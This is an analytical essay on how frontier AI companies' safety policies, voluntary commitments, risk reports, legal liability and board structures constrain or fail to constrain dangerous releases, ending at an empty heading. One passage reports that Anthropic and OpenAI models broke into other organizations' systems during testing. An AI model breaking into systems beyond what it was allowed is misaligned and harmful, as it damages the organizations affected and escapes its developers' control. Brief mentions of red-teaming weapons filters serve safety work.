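The policies differ most on what happens when a model is dangerous and its safeguards are not ready. Companies revise their policies often, so the older texts in this table may no longer be in force.

| Company and date of text | Must it stop? | What if a rival has not stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It must delay training and release if it is clearly ahead, or if every close competitor has strong safeguards | It may continue |
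| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may not release a "High" risk model without safeguards, and must halt development of a "Critical" one until it has defined adequate safeguards | It may adjust its requirements, under four conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may not release a model until a governance body approves the safety case, but has no fixed duty to halt training | Its use of the rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
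| Meta, February 2025 | It must stop development if it cannot reduce a "critical" risk | No explicit exception, but a risk counts only if the model would "uniquely enable" it |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It must pause development and release if it cannot reduce a risk enough | No explicit exception, but it compares a model with tools already available |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It may not release a model without safeguards, but has no duty to halt training | No explicit exception, but only help beyond what public tools offer counts |
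| xAI, August 2025 | Release depends on test scores, with no duty to halt training | No explicit exception |

Meta and Microsoft, which appear to have made the firmest promises to stop, both measure a model's danger against what is already available, so a rival's release can make their own models count as less dangerous. If another company's product already helps people make a weapon, Meta's model no longer "uniquely" enables it. Meta could then go ahead without invoking an exception or telling anyone that its rival had affected the decision. OpenAI's exception looks worse on paper, but the company has promised to announce any use of it.

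A company can also keep a promise easily by setting a low threshold. Under its written promise, xAI could release a model that lied in fewer than half of its answers on a standard honesty test. A company can meet that threshold without sacrificing anything, so meeting it is not evidence of restraint.

### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided that it does four things:

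- It confirms that the risks in the wider world have really changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning is the same as in the two-firm game, where caution achieves less against a reckless rival.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, nevertheless objected to the exception. The same update changed tests for whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy from mandatory to voluntary. The update came days after the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing times.

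The four conditions offer some protection, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. Under the last condition, OpenAI could also remove most of its safeguards if a rival had almost none, because it would still be more protective than the rival. The least careful company could therefore lower the standard for the others.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy went further than OpenAI's. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, it implicitly required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if their development outpaced its safety procedures. This was close to a tied-hands signal, because breaking the promise would have embarrassed a company that had built its reputation on safety.

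Anthropic's written safety policy was less binding than many people assumed. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and warned in the text that the company might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a threshold without similar safeguards.

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic also revised the policy so that its security standard for models that could help with weapons no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic said the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. That may be true, but changing a rule days before having to meet it gives outsiders less reason to trust the company's next rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the requirements changed "somewhat when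 inconvenient".

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, when it rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

In the new policy, Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one company stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

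If Anthropic is about to build a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, it still promises to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

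These promises cover the situations in which stopping is easiest. A company with a clear lead can wait with little risk of being overtaken, and a company whose rivals are all careful loses little by being careful too. The promises don't cover the case that people worry about most, in which a close rival is reckless. Each additional competitor makes the second promise, which depends on every close rival having strong safeguards, less likely to apply. If Anthropic had three close rivals, and each independently had an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all three did would be about 51%.

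Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic has given up hard barriers to releasing a model and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable. Anthropic also admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew its promise before anyone could see whether the promise would hold under pressure. This is a poor result on the test of whether restraint lasts once a rival moves.

Critics sometimes understate the case for the change. A promise that everyone expects a company to break is worth little, and in the race models a conditional promise can support cooperation where an unconditional one would let a rival win. The new policy also added requirements that Anthropic publish a risk report every three to six months and admit when its models pose a significant risk, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. But conditional promises can only get rivals to cooperate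 if those rivals can tell when the promises apply, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know this itself.

An update in April 2026 made clear that, even after the rewrite, Anthropic could pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November it delayed a training run. It also delayed the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. If its rivals were only months behind, as Amodei believes, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that nobody else was close, so the policy probably did not require either delay.

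### Scoring the White House promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the model weights and report publicly on what the models could do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had kept these promises.

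They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its weights to the relevant staff. They then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company received a point only if its own documents showed it had done what it promised.

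| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

xAI is missing because it never signed. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%. Only the lower one can be right, because with 11 zeros and a top score of 66.7%, the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

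The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 combinations, or 75.6%, and the whole team then settled the rest by discussion. If each scorer gave a point about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half of the combinations by chance, so their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The raters initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. The top four companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and each is only one indicator ahead of the next among them, so their order means very little. The gap between these four and Apple is far too large for such disagreement to explain, though Apple signed a year later than the first companies and had less time to publish anything.

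Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. For example, companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without saying what that meant. Wang and colleagues gave the point for this promise only to Google and Inflection, so OpenAI came first without it. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

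Some high scores also took no effort. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, partly because half of the companies made no models that produce either. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Few of the eight commitments required a company to give up speed or revenue, so even a perfect score would not have shown much restraint.

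Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review reached broadly similar conclusions by a different method. In 2024 she asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of testing, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less progress on sharing information and letting outsiders report problems. Both assessments depended on what the companies chose to disclose.

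### The Seoul promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, made a more demanding promise, and four others joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the thresholds at which risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

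The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals carry on, so OpenAI's exception and Anthropic's rewrite are hard to reconcile with it. But each company can argue that it has kept its promise, because it sets its own thresholds.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, according to the research nonprofit METR. All seven companies in the table of policies had one. xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and promised a finished version within three months. In May 2025, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul promises, pointed out that xAI had missed its own date. xAI published the finished version in August, about six weeks after Grok 4 went on sale.

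Trackers like these can show whether a document exists and when it appeared, but it is harder to tell whether a company has followed it. For instance, PauseAI's accusation that Google broke its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro depended partly on whether an "experimental" release counts as deployment.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than written promises. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic came first in five of them, according to Krishan's *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). The industry as a whole did badly on existential threats, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). In the previous edition, no company received an overall grade above C+.

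In the same week, Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that a third-party review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. Unlike a low grade, this finding compares companies with their own earlier promises rather than with an ideal they never accepted.

Expert graders can consider conduct that a checklist would miss. Krishan reported that the panel that ranked Anthropic first also criticized its "questionable military engagements". But the grades depend more on personal judgment than Wang and colleagues' scores do, and averaging can hide disagreement, since seven experts who all give a C produce the same result as a group divided between As and Fs. The institute is also an advocate that organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which is a reason to check the evidence behind each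 grade. Still, Anthropic's first place is hard to attribute to favoritism, because the institute wants a far more drastic slowdown than Anthropic does.

### What companies find when they check themselves

Companies can see evidence that outside scorers cannot, and Anthropic has published some unflattering results. In 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found several small lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its website. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second lapse matters more because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic responded to the late tests partly by relaxing the rule, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

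In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a later and much longer lapse, an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also retroactively revised its assessment of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. During those months, nobody reading its policy could have known that a promised safeguard was incomplete. Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure, which came in one of the risk reports that the February rewrite had introduced.

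Anthropic has met other promises early. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. The deadline was January 2027, and it met the goal in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). However, finding weaknesses is easier than fixing them, and Anthropic gave inadequate filters as its reason for the release hold in November.

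### The August risk report

The most detailed outside check of a safety promise concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as a danger threshold if AI is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. In the same policy, Anthropic promises that its risk reports will be "direct, candid, and informative".

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration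 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR could compare the two versions because it had unusual access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

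METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the estimate is uncertain. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, the rate was 1.9 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

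The August statement may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers needed to know whether Anthropic was near a threshold it had defined, and the public version made the answer sound clearer than the company thought it was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic therefore does not seem to have hidden a dangerous model, but it fell short of its promise of candor.

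A similar problem had come up in May, when METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, which suggests that outside reviews can improve these reports as well as evaluate them.

Readers still cannot check most of METR's own reasoning. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the public now has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. The conditions had been even stricter for an October review of another section, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Jurkovic,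 Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it made no redactions to that review.

The day after METR published its findings, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. On November 9, Anthropic said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model met the threshold. The next day, it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that these statements can both be true, since the report was about a single model and the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

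When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans measures such as ambitious security research and keeping comprehensive records of AI development inside the company. It must also get outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and leaves out important information. It does not have to stop, and it must delay only under the two conditional promises.

A scorer working from public documents would probably have given Anthropic full marks in August, since it had published a 186-page report on time. The shortfall became visible only when someone compared the report with internal evidence. Similarly, no published document could confirm whether OpenAI kept its 2023 promise of computing power for a safety team. Relying on public documents can also penalize a company unfairly, because one that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero. Wang and colleagues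 acknowledge that publishing every detail of security could weaken it.

### When a promise becomes a liability

California was the first American state to give these policies legal force. Its law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a company's compliance with its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

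California's SB 53 makes a company's safety promises enforceable only while they remain in force, and a company can replace a strict framework with a looser one if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has also kept its best-known promises partly separate from the law. According to a footnote in its policy, it addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in the policy does not automatically breach the framework that California enforces.

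The penalty is also small. At its second-quarter 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about 11 minutes. A fine of this size is unlikely to outweigh the gain from moving fast, so it would matter mainly for the publicity, unless the state counted a great many violations.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company can't escape that duty by changing its own safety policy. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of a year's revenue at its second-quarter rate would be about $1.4 billion.

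The Commission has barely begun to use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models had broken into other organizations' systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers the companies' internal testing. If they are right, the law would be weakest during internal testing, the stage at which the models broke into those systems.

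American federal law has no equivalent duty, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. Even if a company does not have to make a safety promise, it can break the law by making one that misleads its customers. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that it asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The inquiry does not establish that either company deceived anyone.

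The agency has used this power for years against companies that break their privacy promises. A first case usually ends in an order about future conduct, and large fines follow only if the company violates the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. That process may be too slow for an industry in which leading models are replaced every few months.

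Vague promises would also be hard to enforce. A court can easily tell whether a company published a report by a certain date. But it would struggle to decide whether Anthropic had "strongly considered" a pause, as its policy promises, or whether a company that signed the White House accord in September had enough layers of internal control.

Legal liability therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and it describes the goals in its new safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". No public evidence shows that legal risk influenced the rewrite, and competition alone is enough to explain it. But a lawyer advising any developer would now recommend softer wording, while Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments that outsiders can verify. A law that sets minimum requirements avoids this conflict,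 because the company no longer chooses how much to promise.

Securities law may already encourage more candid statements. Nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met its research threshold. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus, which gives a company's lawyers a strong reason to disclose bad news. METR's findings, published five days before the amendment, had also made the old wording hard to defend.

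## Boards, trusts and who can overrule a chief executive

The safety policies leave most final decisions to the chief executive and a few colleagues. Whether anyone can overrule them depends on company law and on who holds the votes. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires the chief executive and can fire them or forbid a launch. Microsoft and Amazon work this way. At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, founders hold most of the votes. OpenAI and Anthropic have given people without a financial stake the right to choose some or all of the directors. The White House accord promised board oversight, but what that means therefore varies by company.

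### OpenAI's board fires Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had unusual freedom to put safety ahead of profit. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the company selling ChatGPT, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Investors elected none of the directors, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat.

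OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company.

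The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. On Monday, Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days of his firing. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

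The employees' threat was believable because they could have carried it out with little sacrifice. Microsoft had the computing power and a license to OpenAI's technology, and it was ready to hire them. They also had money at stake, since the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. If the directors had held firm, they might have controlled a nearly empty company while the same people built the same systems at Microsoft, which would have done little to slow the race.

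### The dispute over Toner's paper

One quarrel before the firing concerned *Decoding Intentions*, the CSET brief Toner co-wrote, which compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to colleagues that the brief could hurt OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as academic work. She said in 2024 that Altman had then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Altman has said he disagrees significantly with her recollection of events.

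The paper probably hastened the firing more than it caused it. Sutskever testified that he had been concerned about Altman's leadership for about a year beforehand, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

That testimony comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now competes with it. Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and the trial began in Oakland in April 2026, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. Musk's motives are open to question, but several of the people involved testified under oath.

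Evidence from Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever supports the board's stated reason for removing Altman better than the board itself did in 2023. Murati, the former technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, said he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever had set out his complaints in a 52-page document. He told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI, 93.5 The Lloyd reported.

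Even so, Murati signed the letter demanding Altman's return, and Sutskever voted to reinstate him. In *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, Sutskever explains that he didn't want OpenAI to be destroyed. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to tell the board, and called the firing "amateur city". Some of the people whose support the board needed most either didn't know its case or thought the company's survival mattered more.

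### What the crisis can prove

The crisis shows that a legal right to fire a chief executive may be useless if the staff and the main investor side with the person fired. It is much weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous launch, because this board did not try to stop one. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. However, OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and a director who cannot trust what the chief executive says about safety may not see trust and safety as separate problems.

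A board that delayed one model and published the alarming test results might well succeed where the 2023 board failed, because it would ask much less of employees and investors. Employees would keep their boss and their shares, and investors would lose perhaps a few months of sales.

It is also hard to tell whether the board failed because its structure was weak or because the directors carried out their decision poorly. They surprised Microsoft, gave the staff no evidence and had no lasting replacement ready. Better preparation might have changed the result, or the employees might have left anyway. One public failure also does not show how often boards persuade chief executives to wait, because newspapers seldom report such successes.

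### The Bing test in India

The directors had a more specific reason to doubt what they heard about safety. Because OpenAI and Microsoft both used OpenAI's models, they had created a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable ones before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early version of GPT-4, without first getting the joint board's approval.

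Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied using the model there, but later acknowledged small tests that the joint board had not reviewed beforehand. Microsoft's admission is stronger evidence than Kokotajlo's account, because he had heard about the missing approval secondhand.

Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's outside directors found out about the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it in the meeting. Hagey also wrote that Altman had told the directors the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

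Microsoft's small test of an early chatbot probably put few people at risk, but the breach of procedure is more troubling. The joint board was a rare and promising arrangement because it could bind two companies at once, yet Microsoft went ahead without it. There is no public record that Microsoft was penalized. In The Anh Han's simulations, safety agreements work when somebody punishes violations. Here, only OpenAI was well placed to do so, and it depended on Microsoft for money and computing power.

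The case also shows how much a board's power depends on information. OpenAI's directors could have objected to the test in India, but only if somebody had told them about it.

### OpenAI's new structure

OpenAI later tried to change the structure that had let a nonprofit board fire its chief executive. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and so could challenge the plan. They let a revised version go ahead in October 2025.

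The business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of it, and Microsoft held about 27%. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the two states obtained. The campaign group still considers the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission, but calls it a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Several of the concessions bear on who can stop a launch:

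- The foundation alone can appoint and remove the company's directors.
- The foundation can approve or reject the company's decisions about safety and security, and it can stop a model from being released.
- The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the chair of its Safety and Security Committee, must not sit on the company's board.
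- The Delaware attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance.

The rule about the mission is stricter than the balancing the law usually requires of a public benefit corporation. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), directors deciding a safety question may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all. In principle, a director who voted to release an unsafe model because a delay would cost $2 billion would break the rule.

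But a director could still use the mission to justify competing, by arguing that OpenAI must launch because humanity will be worse off if a less careful company gets ahead. The rule does not exclude this argument, and the same reasoning may lead a frightened leader in the race models to choose speed.

The foundation's right to fire directors is also weaker than it sounds. When the restructuring took effect, the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been judging their own conduct. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* sets out a requirement for two separate directors, which helps a little, but two people are unlikely to be a majority.

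### Has the safety committee ever stopped a release?

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Sam Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024), so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee later that year, and Zico Kolter became chair. The Decoder reported that the committee and the full board could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with security concerns.

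Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee can ask for delays until certain safeguards are in place (Fortune, 2025). He declined to say whether it had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential. In 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Such a committee might make or influence these decisions, but no public record shows that this one did.

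A veto can work without being used if executives don't propose launches they expect the committee to refuse. But from outside, a committee that would never object looks the same. OpenAI could settle part of the question by publishing how many releases the committee delayed each year, which would give competitors no useful information.

The attorneys general are the more important addition, since in 2023 no outside authority had an agreement it could enforce against OpenAI. A threat by employees to leave would not make a state official drop a lawsuit, but the official can agree to change the terms. The agreement therefore constrains OpenAI only as long as both states want it to. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it difficult to go public at a good price, it would not be surprising if the company asked the states to modify the agreement.

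### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to solve the same problem by creating the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than placing a charity above the company. The trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and it holds special shares that elect some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who designed the trust, explained that the number of directors the trust elects would increase gradually. The trust now has the right to choose four of the seven directors. The trustees choose their own successors.

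In April 2026, Anthropic said in an announcement quoted by Kingston that directors chosen by the trust were a majority of the board for the first time. The majority ended less than seven weeks later, when one of the trust's four directors resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in late October. This left three directors on each side, and Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive break most ties, as loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust, which was responsible for filling the seat, therefore controlled the board only on paper for at least five months.

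The trust has little authority over particular launches. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. But according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing for its public offering states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust's main power is to choose directors, who can overrule management. It can also reject a risk report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models, but ordinary launches don't need its approval.

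Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, both hold seats that the trust does not fill. If all three directors in such seats supported him, all four directors chosen by the trust would have to vote to remove him.

The trustees may also be better suited to judging executives than to judging models. They include Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; a national security expert; and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees like these could recognize an executive who was misleading them, but they would need help to recognize a misleading test of whether a model can assist with a biological weapon.

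### Changing or overruling the trust

Anthropic's investors have always had the power to end the trust. An academic paper that Fortune covered in June 2026 describes Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's, but notes that a supermajority of investors can terminate the arrangement. The designers meant this as protection against trustees who behaved badly, but investors could also use it to abolish the trust if the trustees acted properly against investors' interests.

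The public offering in November 2026 added a third center of power, Anthropic's seven co-founders. Through a company they own together, they hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They also use this share to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The share has no economic value, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders can't agree on a vote, the share follows the split among public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

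The founders have three board seats to the trust's four, but the trust does not fully control one of its seats. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse and let Anthropic's employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If employees sided with the founders, the holder of that seat could give the founders' three directors a majority. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

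At OpenAI in 2023, employees overruled the board by threatening to leave. Anthropic has written a milder version of that power into its rules. This could make a crisis less destructive, because a vote would replace a mass resignation, but it also gives people whose wealth depends on the share price a say over a safety body. Whether that helps or hurts restraint depends on what the employees want, and many joined because of Anthropic's concern for safety.

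Outside shareholders will find it hard to defend the trust if management ignores it. Sharma (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that, to enforce the trust agreement in court, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. At a valuation of $2 trillion, that could mean owning stock worth tens of billions of dollars or more. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement, so the trustees would probably have to enforce it themselves.

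### Founders' votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Other founders keep control with shares that carry extra votes. Suppose a founder owns 13% of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote. For every 100 shares, the founder has 130 votes and the others have 87, which gives the founder about 60%. Mark Zuckerberg is in roughly this position at Meta, so he can replace directors who oppose him, and the other shareholders combined cannot outvote him.

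Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a similar arrangement at Alphabet, where together they hold slightly more than half the votes. Neither is chief executive. They could replace the directors and, through them, Sundar Pichai, but only if they agreed with each other or won over enough other shareholders.

Musk's control of SpaceX is tighter still. Before SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, he owned about 42% of SpaceX's equity and had about 79% of its votes. The merger will have changed the exact figures. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, the year Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission.

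| Company | Who can stop a launch | Who can remove the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman; the foundation's safety committee | The company's board, whose members the foundation appoints |
| Anthropic | Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the trust in one special case; the board | The board, with four seats for the trust and three for the founders |
| Alphabet | Pichai and internal review bodies | The board, which Page and Brin can replace together |
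| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board in law; in practice, nobody against his wishes |
| SpaceX/xAI | Musk | The board in law; in practice, nobody against his wishes |
| Microsoft | Nadella and senior executives | A board that ordinary shareholders elect |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy and senior executives | A board that ordinary shareholders elect, with Jeff Bezos as its chair |

Boards can intervene at all seven companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic have a separate body whose stated job is to put the public's interest first. Lower-level reviewers at any of the companies can recommend against a launch, as two did with Bard, but senior executives can ignore the advice.

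### Can a founder afford restraint?

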